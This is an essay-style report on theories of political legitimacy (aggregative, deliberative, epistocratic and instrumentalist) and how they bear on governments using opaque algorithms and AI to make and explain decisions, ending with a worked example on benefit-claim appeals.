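# Procedural and deliberative legitimacy when AI takes part in governing

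## What procedural and deliberative theories of legitimacy say

Political legitimacy is what makes an exercise of power over people rightful. A tax office and a protection racket both take money under threat, but most people believe the tax office at least sometimes has a right to. Philosophers have traced that right to the consent of the governed, the benefits of government, or the superior knowledge of those in charge. Procedural theorists trace it at least partly to how a decision is made, not only to how good the decision is. Deliberative theorists have a particular procedure in mind, in which free and equal people exchange reasons before they decide.

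These theorists were mostly thinking of parliaments, courts and elections. Public bodies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to make, prepare, explain and carry out decisions, and to handle what citizens send in. This report calls that practice AI-mediated governance. Even if an AI system does all of this competently, people can still ask whether anyone had the right to govern that way. The answer depends on what legitimacy requires, which philosophers dispute.

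### One policy, adopted twice

Suppose that an unelected governor orders drivers to pay a charge for entering a city centre on weekdays. The air gets cleaner and the buses run on time. Two years later, a new constitution abolishes government by decree. An elected council hears from drivers and shopkeepers, then adopts the charge by majority vote, with the same rate and hours. Proceduralists think this changes the relationship between the city and its drivers in an important way, because the drivers have now had a say in the decision and can vote out the people who made it.

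This change is separate from any change in public opinion, although "legitimacy" sometimes refers to opinion. The sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when the people under it believed in its right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber cared about this belief because faith in a social order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. But the belief (perceived legitimacy) and the right can move in opposite directions. If the city adored its governor and despises its council, the charge lost perceived legitimacy on the same day it gained legitimacy by procedural standards. Survey evidence that people accept decisions by machines concerns only perceived legitimacy. Some theorists do make belief part of the right itself. David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms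 of people's beliefs, which requires more than that they happen to approve of it.

The vote did not make the charge more just either, because a flat fee still weighs more on a cleaner than on a banker. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, held that legitimacy makes weaker demands than justice, so institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) argued that a majority's law can bind citizens who do not think it the most reasonable one available, provided that officials and citizens reasoned about it in the right way. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher in the republican tradition, separates the two ideas further. For him, a state is just if the order it imposes promotes everyone's freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A perfectly just charge could therefore be illegitimate. Rawls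 thought that just institutions are always legitimate, but this does not commit him to calling the governor legitimate, since a system that denies people the vote already fails his test of justice.

The remaining consideration is results, and the air was equally clean under the governor and the council. Anyone who judges legitimacy by results alone must either find some other difference between them (perhaps governors are more likely to make a bad decision next time) or accept that the vote added no legitimacy.

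### Why counting preferences is not enough

On the simplest account, the vote added a measure of what people want. This aggregative view holds that a decision is legitimate because it combines people's existing preferences by a suitable rule. A theorem supports the view when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter break a tie by changing their mind. If those properties make a count fair, the council's yes-or-no vote on the charge was a fair count.

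A third option creates a problem for the account. A three-member committee can spend the money from the charge on buses (A), road repairs (B) or refunds to households (C).

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by 2 to 1. Members 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by 2 to 1. Whichever option the committee picks, a majority prefers another. Counting first choices gives each option one vote, and awarding two points for a first place and one for a second gives each three points. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three rankings, held by different members, so a rule that treats members alike and options alike gives no basis for picking any one option.

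The chairwoman can still get a winner by holding two votes. If she starts with A against B, A wins but then loses to C. If she starts with B against C, B wins but then loses to A. If she starts with C against A, C wins but then loses to B. The option she holds back for the second vote always wins, even though nobody's preferences change.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while respecting unanimity, judging each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and making nobody a dictator. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from such results that if the outcome depends on the voting rule and the order of votes as well as on what people want, a vote cannot reveal the will of the people,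 and there may be no such will. He thought elections were still useful for removing officials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* presents Riker's school as a radical threat to deliberative democracy, because its members consider it an illusion that there is a common good for laws to serve.

A proceduralist can accept Riker's mathematics and still deny that legitimacy ever depended on a prior popular will. Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher, described this position in 1996 as the view that the results of properly conducted discussion and decision are legitimate because of how they were reached. The committee needs a fair way to settle a disagreement, and it can have one even when there is no hidden answer to find. But the chairwoman determined the winner by choosing the order, so a proceduralist has to say that a fair procedure also shares control of the agenda.

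Deliberative theorists add that people's rankings can change. Rawls describes deliberating citizens as people who expect that discussion may revise their opinions, which don't simply reflect their private interests. Suppose member 3 hears that the roads are too potholed for new buses to use, and moves B above A. Now B beats both A and C by 2 to 1, and the cycle is gone. Discussion won't always remove a cycle, though, and it can also create one. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), a founding essay of the field, Joshua Cohen accepted that even ideal deliberation may not produce reasons that convince everybody, in which case it has to end in a majority vote.

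### What a coin toss lacks

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, asks why anyone who rests legitimacy on fairness alone wouldn't settle decisions by flipping a coin, which gives both sides the same chance. In the three-way deadlock, rolling a die would treat the committee members equally. If nobody wants a city to set its taxes that way, then a vote must have something that a fair lottery lacks.

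In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano argues that democracy has authority because it treats people as equals in a way they can see. He starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and tend to mistake their own interests for everyone's. A ruler may sincerely weigh all interests equally, but he relies on his own judgment, and people who disagree with him cannot recognise the result as equal treatment. Even the losers can recognise an equal say in the decision. On this account, only a democracy publicly treats people as equals. Rolling a die also treats them equally, but it ignores what they think. The argument does not support a majority that votes to disenfranchise a minority, because doing so destroys the equality that gave its vote authority.

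Pettit appeals to freedom. In his sense, a person suffers domination when someone else can interfere with her at will, even if that person is kind. Drivers under the benevolent governor were in this position. To escape it, citizens need an equal share of control over the state. Elections alone do not provide this, because a majority can dominate too. In *Republicanism* (1997) Pettit therefore called for a "contestatory" democracy, in which citizens can effectively challenge what government does. He asked for three things: public bodies that base decisions on considerations they can state, so that citizens have something to challenge; channels for objection open to every group; and a forum that hears complaints and responds to them. He gives past consent much less weight than citizens' continuing ability to object.

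Fabienne Peter, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, looked instead at how a procedure treats what people know. Under what she called pure epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if it results from democratic deliberation that is both politically and epistemically fair. Suppose the council gives every resident a vote on the charge, but at the hearing it takes the traffic engineers at their word and dismisses the bus drivers without examining what they say. This gives the engineers an unjustified privilege, whatever the result of the vote. The view is "pure" because legitimacy doesn't depend on an independent standard of the right decision.

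Peter also identified a dilemma for anyone who makes political equality a condition of legitimacy. If equality requires that people have comparable resources and abilities to take part, then much social policy has to be in place before legitimate deliberation can begin, and citizens no longer get to decide it. If it requires only the same formal rights, the rich and articulate will dominate the discussion. More recently, Peter has moved away from pure proceduralism. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2023), she defends a hybrid view, on which respect for the citizens' will is only part of what makes a decision legitimate. She worries about a democratic government that fails to protect its population from, say, the effects of climate change.

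Estlund's view is also mixed, because he thinks a legitimate procedure must have some tendency to get things right. People must be able to hold, on terms acceptable to every "qualified" (roughly, reasonable) point of view, that it does better than chance and is the best such procedure, or close to it. Rolling a die fails this test because it does no better than chance. A panel of experts might be more accurate than a vote, but Estlund rejects rule by experts because not every qualified point of view has to accept that these experts know best. A citizen who loses a vote can think the majority was wrong and still see why its decision stands, as someone might with a jury's verdict.

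### Results as the only test

Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, thinks a way of governing is legitimate if, over time, it produces better results than any feasible alternative. The procedure has no weight of its own in his view. In the version that Arneson and Steven Wall defend, results are judged against an ideal egalitarian distribution. On that standard, taking away some people's political equality would not make a government less legitimate if it brought society closer to equality overall. The choice between governor and council would depend on which of them adopts better policies over the years. The charge doesn't help decide between them, since both adopted it.

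This position, instrumentalism, has real force, because a proceduralist must sometimes tell the victims of a bad policy that it was nevertheless legitimate, which is uncomfortable. Instrumentalists can also support democracy. They can cite Amartya Sen's finding that democracies prevent famines, and some rely on the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of three voters will be right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 is almost certainly wrong. A defence of democracy on these grounds therefore depends on facts about voters and about whatever might replace them.

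Rawls, Christiano and others reply that political equality is itself one of the most important kinds of equality, so trading it for a better distribution of something else is not obviously a gain. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects that instrumentalist arguments imply that once somebody has reliably identified the correct decision, everyone who disagrees ought to defer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, this misconceives citizens as sources of information for tracking the right answer, when they are people to whom others owe a justification. Peter thinks that such worries about deference go too far, and that a legitimate system may sometimes require it. Lafont's objection still identifies where the two sides disagree, since she thinks the losers are owed a justification and instrumentalists don't require one.

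### Reasons exchanged and reasons available

Deliberative theorists agree with Lafont that those who govern owe the governed reasons. They disagree about whether anyone has to hear them.

Rawls asked what reasons could entitle citizens to coerce one another. According to his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is legitimate only when its holders exercise it in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse. Under the related idea of public reason, they must justify that power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* connects this idea to a conception of persons as free and equal. On this view, nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority, so anyone who claims authority must justify it to everyone under it.

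The reason must be one that people can be expected to accept, not just understand. Rawls gives the example of Michael Servetus, a theologian burned at the stake in Calvin's Geneva. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but Calvin had no reason that he could expect Servetus to accept as a free and equal citizen. Rawls calls this requirement the criterion of reciprocity, and he thinks that denying others a basic liberty normally violates it.

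In Rawls's account, public reason governs constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and it binds judges, officials and candidates for office, but not the press or private associations. An everyday decision such as a road charge falls mostly outside it and gets its legitimacy indirectly, from the constitution under which the council acts. Rawls's test requires officials to sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer, "were we to state them," are sufficient, and to reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept them. It does not make stating those reasons to anyone a condition of legitimacy.

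Jonathan Quong similarly holds that coercion is legitimate if it is supported by substantive reasons that one can expect all reasonable people to endorse. Gerald Gaus requires less agreement. In his view, reasonable people need only converge on the decision, each for their own reasons, and the convergence can be hypothetical. None of these three philosophers makes legitimacy depend on an actual conversation.

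The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a discourse principle, under which a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. His principle of democracy applies this to legislation. A statute can claim legitimacy only if it can win the assent of all citizens in a process of discussion and lawmaking that is itself lawfully set up. Under the rules of discourse, anyone able to speak and act may take part, introduce or question any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them.

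Habermas (1998) argued that imagining oneself in everyone else's situation works only where people share much the same conditions of life and interests. Where they do not, even a thoughtful official who tries to imagine the whole exchange will imagine the others wrongly, and each person has to test the norm from her own understanding of herself and the world. The governor could have pictured a night-shift nurse who drives because no bus runs at four in the morning, but he is more likely to have pictured a commuter.

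Critics doubt that the contrast is as sharp as Habermas made it. No real discussion can include everyone whom a norm affects, least of all the unborn, so Habermas has to let participants speak for the absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him argues that if two people may conduct a discourse on behalf of all humanity, it is hard to see what they have that one conscientious person lacks. William Scheuerman points out that Habermas expected opinion to flow from informal public discussion into parliament and from there into administration, but never specified where or how it would reach the administrators. This gap makes his theory harder to apply to a government office.

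Rawls's theory also makes the contrast less sharp. In addition to the conditional test, he set out an ideal of public reason, which officials meet only if they explain their positions on fundamental questions to other citizens. He asked citizens to repudiate officials who violate this ideal. He considered these duties moral rather than legal, because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech.

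Cohen's view is somewhere in between. In a passage quoted by Peter, in *Deliberative democracy*, he describes citizens who justify the terms of their association to one another through public argument, and who regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that they make free public deliberation possible. In his ideal deliberative procedure, the participants are free and equal, give reasons for their proposals, and look for an agreement that everyone can accept for those reasons. An outcome is legitimate if it *could* be the object of such an agreement, which resembles Rawls's view. But Cohen wanted real institutions to mirror the ideal procedure, and that requires people to actually argue with one another. Real institutions also have to deal with inequalities of power, which the ideal stipulates away, as Cohen later acknowledged in words reproduced in a comment on Crooked Timber's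 *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009).

Lafont favors exchange, but she notes that nothing guarantees that the deliberative and democratic commitments will always be compatible. A panel of twelve, for example, may argue very well about the charge and still leave out the rest of the city.

AI systems that write fluent text give this dispute practical importance. It might have looked academic when the only way to find out what reasons people could accept was to talk to them. Suppose the city has an AI system write an argument for the charge, the best one that any reasonable driver could accept, and then files it where nobody will read it. If the argument is sound, the charge passes Quong's test, because suitable reasons exist. For Habermas, nobody has yet justified the charge to anyone. Rawls is usually grouped with Quong, but he is harder to place. He asks what those who exercise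 power sincerely believe, so an argument that no official has read does not meet his test either.

### Four features and three verdicts

Proceduralists of different schools look for much the same things when they examine an actual decision. Four features matter most.

Contestability is the power of an affected person to challenge a decision before someone able and willing to change it. It corrects mistakes and keeps officials from acting as they please, which is why Pettit considers it so important. A driver who is billed because a camera misread her number plate needs an adjudicator who can cancel the bill. A helpline whose staff can only tell her the balance does not make the bill contestable.

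Reason-giving means telling the people affected by a decision, or the public, what considerations it rests on. People can then assess the decision, and the driver knows what she would have to dispute. For either to work, the stated reasons need to match the operative reasons, meaning the considerations that actually produced the decision. If the council cites congestion when it really imposed the charge to cover a budget shortfall, drivers can refute the congestion argument completely and the charge will stay in place.

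Equal participation exists when each member has the same standing and a comparable chance to influence a common decision. Its purpose, as Christiano describes it, is to treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. One vote each is not enough, as the committee's chairwoman showed by choosing the order. Equal participation also does not apply to every decision. Residents should have an equal say in whether the city charges drivers at all, but they should not vote on whether the camera misread a particular number plate.

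Accountability requires an identifiable holder of power who must inform a forum, such as a court, a parliament or the electorate, answer its questions and face consequences before it. Officials who expect to answer for their decisions have a reason to take care, and if things go wrong anyway, the public knows whom to dismiss. Even Riker accepted that elections let voters dismiss officials. Contestability lets people get a decision changed, whereas accountability imposes consequences on the person who made it. Either can happen without the other, since the driver can get her money back while the official who ignored a thousand such errors keeps his post, or he can resign in disgrace without her getting a refund.

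Each of these features can exist in outward form without serving its function. A feature is *preserved* when it still does its job, like a town hall suggestion box that a clerk opens every week so the council can discuss the slips and sometimes act on them. A feature is *hollowed out* when its form remains but it does its job poorly or not at all, as when the council cuts the clerk's post and residents keep posting slips that nobody reads. A feature is *simulated* when only its outward form was ever produced, as when another town puts up a box for decoration and never has anyone open it.

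Simulation in this sense can happen without a plan to deceive, since the second town may have meant to appoint someone and forgotten. Part of a decision can also be genuine while another part is simulated. A public body can give honest reasons and offer no appeal, or the reverse. A resident with a slip in her hand cannot tell the three boxes apart by looking. She would have to find out who has the key, when that person last used it, and whether a slip has ever changed anything.

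## Whether rule by algorithm is illegitimate even when it decides well

For an instrumentalist, there is a good case for replacing officials with an algorithm that governs better than they do. Political philosophers first had this debate about human experts, and the best-known argument against rule by algorithm borrows its structure from it.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, gave rule by the wise its name, from the Greek word for knowledge. He treats epistocracy as a threat because anyone who thinks some political decisions are better than others can end up arguing for it. The argument goes like this:

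1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone made them.
2. In every society, a small group knows better than everyone else what those standards require.
3. If a group knows better, it should have political authority over everyone else.
4. Therefore, that group should rule.

Denying the first premise makes it hard to say what is wrong with a government that causes a famine. Denying the second means holding that everyone has about the same political knowledge, which few people believe. Estlund instead attacks the third premise. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some further principle has to connect knowledge to authority, and Estlund thinks every reasonable citizen would have to be able to accept it. Suppose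 economists got extra votes. A reasonable citizen could doubt that economists judge policy better, and for Estlund the possibility of that doubt defeats their claim to the extra votes, even if they do judge better.

This standard may be too demanding. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, argues that it would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Estlund, however, distinguishes democracy from epistocracy. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, he grants that a majority rules over a minority, but says there is something more to a regime justified by invidious comparisons between citizens. An outvoted citizen does not have to concede that her neighbours are wiser than she is.

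### From experts to algorithms

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher adapted the argument to computers. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance organised around computer algorithms. The algorithms collect and sort the data behind decisions, and so shape how people in the system deal with the data, with each other and with the public. The sociologist A. Aneesh, who used the word earlier, contrasted algocracies with markets, where prices structure what people do, and bureaucracies, where rules do.

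A tax office can be both a bureaucracy and an algocracy. Its algorithm might pick people to audit only when an inspector asks, run all day and issue recommendations that inspectors can refuse, or send out the summonses itself. Danaher counts all three as algocratic, so his argument covers systems in which a human makes the final decision.

People object to algorithmic decision systems for two reasons, which Danaher thinks they often confuse. The hiddenness concern is about privacy, because organisations collect and use data covertly. The opacity concern is that nobody can follow how the system gets from data to decision. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, the tax office could have consent for every record it holds and still be unable to explain why its model picked out a particular baker, or it could gather records in secret and apply a simple rule that anyone could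 follow. Danaher thinks that opacity is the concern that bears on political legitimacy, and that attention to privacy has obscured it.

His own argument is that legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits both, and so threatens legitimacy. He holds a mixed view of legitimacy, on which outcomes count as well as procedures, so the threat counts against this reliance but does not by itself settle whether it is legitimate.

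Danaher says citizens need to understand more than an algorithm's purpose. Most taxpayers could grasp that a model looks for likely evaders, but he argues that respecting them as equals also means letting them scrutinise the factors that drive the selection, though they don't need to understand every detail. He illustrates the problem with Amazon's "chaotic storage" warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item on whatever shelf has room. The workers know the system's purpose but cannot find anything without it. He fears that public bodies could gradually end up in the same position by adopting simple systems first and then deferring to ones that no person can follow.

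Danaher gives three reasons why officials can't easily choose a comprehensible system instead. Companies protect their software as trade secrets, and governments keep their methods confidential so that people can't game them. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from large datasets, and their programmers often can't explain a particular output. And each algorithm depends on others written by different teams, so someone who understood one component still wouldn't understand the result.

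The weak point in Danaher's first premise is the word "participate". The premise is plausible for the choice of tax law, but people don't participate in calculating their own tax bills as they do in elections, and we wouldn't expect them to. For an individual assessment, a taxpayer needs to understand enough to contest it.

### Whether the objection to experts reaches machines

Estlund's question about who made the expert boss seems to apply equally well to a computer. But Danaher adopts only Estlund's demand for reasons that people can access and understand. In a footnote, he sets aside Estlund's arguments based on suspicion of an elite, because he thinks they assume rule by a stable group of superior people.

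People can reasonably doubt machines as well as human experts, but more so for some tasks than others. Suppose a model recommends the level of a city's road charge. Somebody had to decide how to weigh air quality against workers' wages before anyone could train or test the model, and a reasonable citizen can reject that choice however well the model performs. But if the model only checks whether a claimant earned more than a legal limit, auditors can compare its answers with payslips, and after enough comparisons it is no longer reasonable to doubt that it does this job well. Peter similarly argues that human expertise can ground political authority, but that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Estlund's reply is therefore a stronger objection to machines that make policy than to machines that apply it.

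His objection to invidious comparisons applies less well to rule by machine. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than its owner, but she does not feel ranked below a fellow citizen. If that insult were the main thing wrong with epistocracy, rule by machine might be an improvement on rule by economists. The obvious reply is that people design the machine, so citizens are still ranked below its designers. Danaher accepts that this is often true, and says it would reduce the threat of algocracy to the threat of epistocracy, which is no comfort. He adds that even the designers may not fully understand some systems.

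Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's reply does not block every argument for epistocracy. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, agrees with Estlund that superior knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to power, just as a nutritionist may not force a diet on you. He argues instead that incompetent people should not hold power over others. This argument suits the case for rule by algorithm rather well, since it only requires showing that officials are bad at their jobs, but it doesn't establish what may replace them.

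Landa and Pevnick argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the competent, in ways that avoid the usual objections to epistocracy. If a parliament adopts a model by statute and can repeal that statute, the model's defenders can appeal to the vote as well as to the model's accuracy.

### Why Danaher sees no easy way out

One response to the threat is to refuse or dismantle algocratic systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since the technology that feeds them is everywhere and people stop noticing it. His main objection is moral, because these systems can do good. Tax evasion deprives public services of money, for example, and algorithms find patterns in financial records that understaffed agencies miss. Algorithms might also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' implicit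 bias, and even suspects that some of the unease about it comes from a majority that benefits from human bias. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks those biases can be reduced. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) finds that the algocratic threat has troubling implications for social justice, but that governments still seem to have good reasons to rely on these systems.

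The other response is accommodation, which means keeping the algorithms and finding some way for people to remain involved. Danaher considers four proposals.

The first is human review, which the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive, since replaced, already required for some automated decisions. Danaher objects that a reviewer can't assess a process that no human can interpret. If lawmakers permit only interpretable systems, ordinary citizens and judges will still need specialists to interpret them, and the specialists will become the new elite. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, similarly argues that two popular remedies, publishing how a system works and telling people what would have changed its output, create problematic relationships of dependence. She proposes explanations designed to help the public scrutinise power.

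The second proposal is to improve human minds with drugs or implants. Danaher defended a version of this in 2013, but he now thinks modest enhancement would only even out differences between people, and none of them would understand a system that uses billions of data points. The third proposal is "sousveillance", in which citizens point cameras and sensors back at the authorities. This gives citizens more data but doesn't help them understand how an algorithm uses it.

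Finally, citizens could each have their own algorithm to interpret the government's. This idea seems less unusual than it did in 2016, since anyone can now paste an official letter into a chatbot, but Danaher's objections still apply. Large organisations control the data, somebody else has to build the assistant, and a person who defers to it has not understood the decision. He cites evidence from chess teams of humans and computers, in which strong players could handicap their team by second-guessing the computer too often. He regards merging human minds with the machines as speculative, and he doubts that the individual agent whom liberal politics is meant to respect would survive it.

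He thinks combining legal review with enhancement is the most viable option, but he is not confident that the enhancement will arrive in time. His pessimism depends heavily on his claim that a reviewer must understand the model, but sometimes she could ignore the model and decide the case again herself.

### What the public must be able to check

Danaher gives too little support for his premise that people need to understand a decision even when it is a good one. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends the importance of understanding by starting from power, by which he means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Algorithms concentrate this power. For example, a company that supplies risk scores to courts across a country can affect bail decisions in dozens of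 places by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

Power of this kind is in tension with freedom and equality, even when its holder uses it well. Lazar therefore wants limits at three points:

- **Beforehand**, the community confines power to defined purposes and to the minimum that those purposes need.
- **During its exercise**, the holder follows rules that people know in advance, treats like cases alike, and lets a person see the evidence against her and answer it.
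- **Afterwards**, affected people or their representatives can challenge the decision and ultimately replace those who made it.

He adds a separate condition, which he calls authority: the community must have authorised this holder to exercise this power. (He reserves "legitimacy" for the limits, whereas most theorists would say that rightful power requires both.)

These conditions do little good if nobody can tell whether the holder of power meets them. This is the reason for the publicity requirement, which is that members of the community be able to determine whether power is being exercised properly. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick a thousand litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. Lazar doubts that the stranger has given you any reason to obey, even if the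 computer did select him.

Finally, people can check a decision only if they can find out how it came about and who made it. So the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, primarily to the whole community that authorises them, but also to the individual concerned. This duty is distinct from an individual's legal right to an explanation. Lazar requires only that officials be able to explain a decision on demand, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can use. Such a citizen needs to know what rules and evidence a system applies, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its answer, and which people are responsible for it. Where publishing these details would let people game the system or help an enemy army, citizens' representatives can examine them in private.

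Lazar says that if you cannot tell whether someone is treating you as an equal, you are not being treated as one. That seems too strong, since an official might treat two claimants exactly alike behind closed doors. But the argument still works with the weaker claim that if nobody can see how the official decides, nobody can hold her to the limits on her power. The claimants then depend on her goodwill, which Pettit called domination.

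*Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from Christiano's theory. An agency has authority only because it carries out what a democratic legislature decided, so citizens need to be able to see whether it does. For that, the people affected need access to reasons that connect the law to the facts of the particular case.

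Beckman and colleagues think machine learning threatens both requirements. A typical system classifies someone by her statistical resemblance to other people. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she owns a sports car and drivers of sports cars often speed. Her resemblance to those drivers is not a reason about her, however accurate the prediction. Access is difficult for several reasons that reinforce one another: the system's internal code is unreadable, researchers lack a good theory of why the system works, officials and the public misunderstand it, humans struggle to anticipate its failures, and its owner may keep it secret.

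### Reasons that everyone could accept

A public body can disclose its reasons for a decision even when those reasons are bad. It might, for example, openly announce that its model marks down people with foreign surnames. In 2018 the computer scientist Reuben Binns proposed Rawls's idea of public reason as a further test. According to Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Binns argues that when those who run a system disagree with those subject to it, public reasons give them common ground and limit what the decision-makers may legitimately do.

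Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reason can settle the detailed questions that arise in deploying an algorithm. Rawls designed it for constitutional essentials, on which he thought citizens had enough in common to reach answers. A tool that predicts reoffending, for example, can be set to raise fewer false alarms, so that fewer harmless people are detained, but it will then miss more of the people who do go on to offend. Reasonable citizens disagree about the right balance, and no reason that all of them accept will settle it. Stone and Mittelstadt make exceptions for systems so pervasive that they have become part of society's basic structure, and for groups, such as some professions, whose members share much more than citizens in general do.

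This shows that public reason isn't enough to design an algorithm, but Binns proposed it as a constraint. That constraint can rule out the penalty for foreign surnames without settling how many false alarms are tolerable. A legislature can then vote on the remaining questions.

### Officials are opaque too

The same objection may apply to human officials, such as those in a benefits office. They follow hunches, and the reasons they write down may be rationalisations. If legitimacy requires officials to give the reasons that actually produced a decision, perhaps no government has ever been legitimate.

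Lazar thinks this takes too bleak a view of human reasoning, but his better reply is that institutional explanations don't depend on knowing what an official was thinking. An office can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it had, who decided, and whether similar people got similar answers. He thinks algorithmic systems could meet the same demands if public bodies insisted on it. Given the objection, critics can still ask for a record that others can test, but not for perfect insight into a machine, because they never had such insight into human officials.

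Beckman and colleagues also concede that nothing is lost when a camera takes over a police officer's job of matching a driver's face to her licence. The officer can't explain how he recognises her, and nobody asks him to. The loss occurs where a model replaces a step for which officials used to give reasons.

A different reply is that human offices have a virtue unrelated to clarity, which is internal resistance. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes bureaucracies as places where officials with different perspectives and incentives contest decisions, and holds that a liberal state depends on this. A minister who wants to cut off her opponents' pensions needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse or leak the order. A model that does their work will do neither unless someone designs it to. But the same resistance lets officials obstruct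 a lawful reform that voters chose, so the argument supports keeping some people in the process without showing that an office full of them is legitimate.

A related objection is that most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over an inferior one that doctors can explain, so we might choose government in the same way. Lazar replies that medicine is different because trials can verify that the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A claimant and an agency with orders to cut spending want different things. Many political decisions also have no agreed outcome that a trial could measure.

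### Whether the critics have found the right fault

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, agrees that rule by algorithm seems intuitively illegitimate but thinks Danaher has oversimplified why. Volkov argues that opacity delegitimises a government only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties and the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers, however, do not seem to have those duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards developed for human government apply to them with less force, and that critics need new grounds for their objection.

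This is a serious problem for an argument against a government run entirely by algorithms, but it is less serious for the cases that exist. When a ministry uses a model to refuse benefits, the ministry still has duties to the claimants. Lazar assigns the duty of explanation to the people who exercise power through the system, so his argument does not require a computer to have duties. If no such people were left, a proceduralist could object that the public had nobody to question or dismiss.

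Stone and Mittelstadt argue more broadly that writers on automated decisions often discuss something other than legitimacy. Some measure only perceived legitimacy, which is an especially poor guide for automated systems because people stop questioning what they use every day and numbers look objective. Others show that a system is inaccurate, unfair or inefficient. These are real faults, but they concern how someone uses power rather than why that person is entitled to it. Being much better with money than a spendthrift friend doesn't entitle you to manage his bank account. Critics who object only to a system's errors have little basis for objecting once the vendor fixes them.

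The distinction is also a problem for some proceduralists. Stone and Mittelstadt put transparency and contestability on the "how" side too. Even a fully open appeals process does not authorise the firm that wrote the scoring rule. Lazar can accept this because he treats authorisation as a separate requirement, but Danaher's two premises do not include it.

Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that theories of legitimacy developed for the state don't apply well to automated systems. Consent must be informed and voluntary, but a defendant can't voluntarily consent to a risk tool when the court offers no alternative. They think public reason fails too, for the same reasons they give against Binns. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters wouldn't have to choose statistical methods, just as Parliament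 authorises and restricts insurers without setting anyone's premium. They concede that real democracies distribute influence unequally, and they treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

They demand fresh authorisation when automation changes who holds power or what kind of power it is, but not every time an office buys a computer. For instance, they demand it when a contractor has to decide what a vague statute means in order to program it. This focus seems right, because the contractor's choice can govern thousands of cases before any legislator hears of it.

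### One hundred thousand claims

A hypothetical example helps separate these arguments. An agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, each with a correct answer under the statute. Every error is a wrongful refusal, and every successful appeal corrects one. Officials make more mistakes than an opaque model, but they send claimants letters with reasons, so claimants know what to dispute and the tribunal knows which part of the decision to examine.

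| | Officials | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 6,000 | 500 |
| Errors left standing | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of errors corrected | 75% | about 17% |

The model's first decisions are right 97 percent of the time and the officials' only 92 percent, yet the model ends up leaving 500 more people wrongly without money. If the aim is to have as few errors as possible at the end, anyone who compared only first decisions would choose the worse system. So contestability can matter even to an instrumentalist, because it helps make the whole arrangement accurate.

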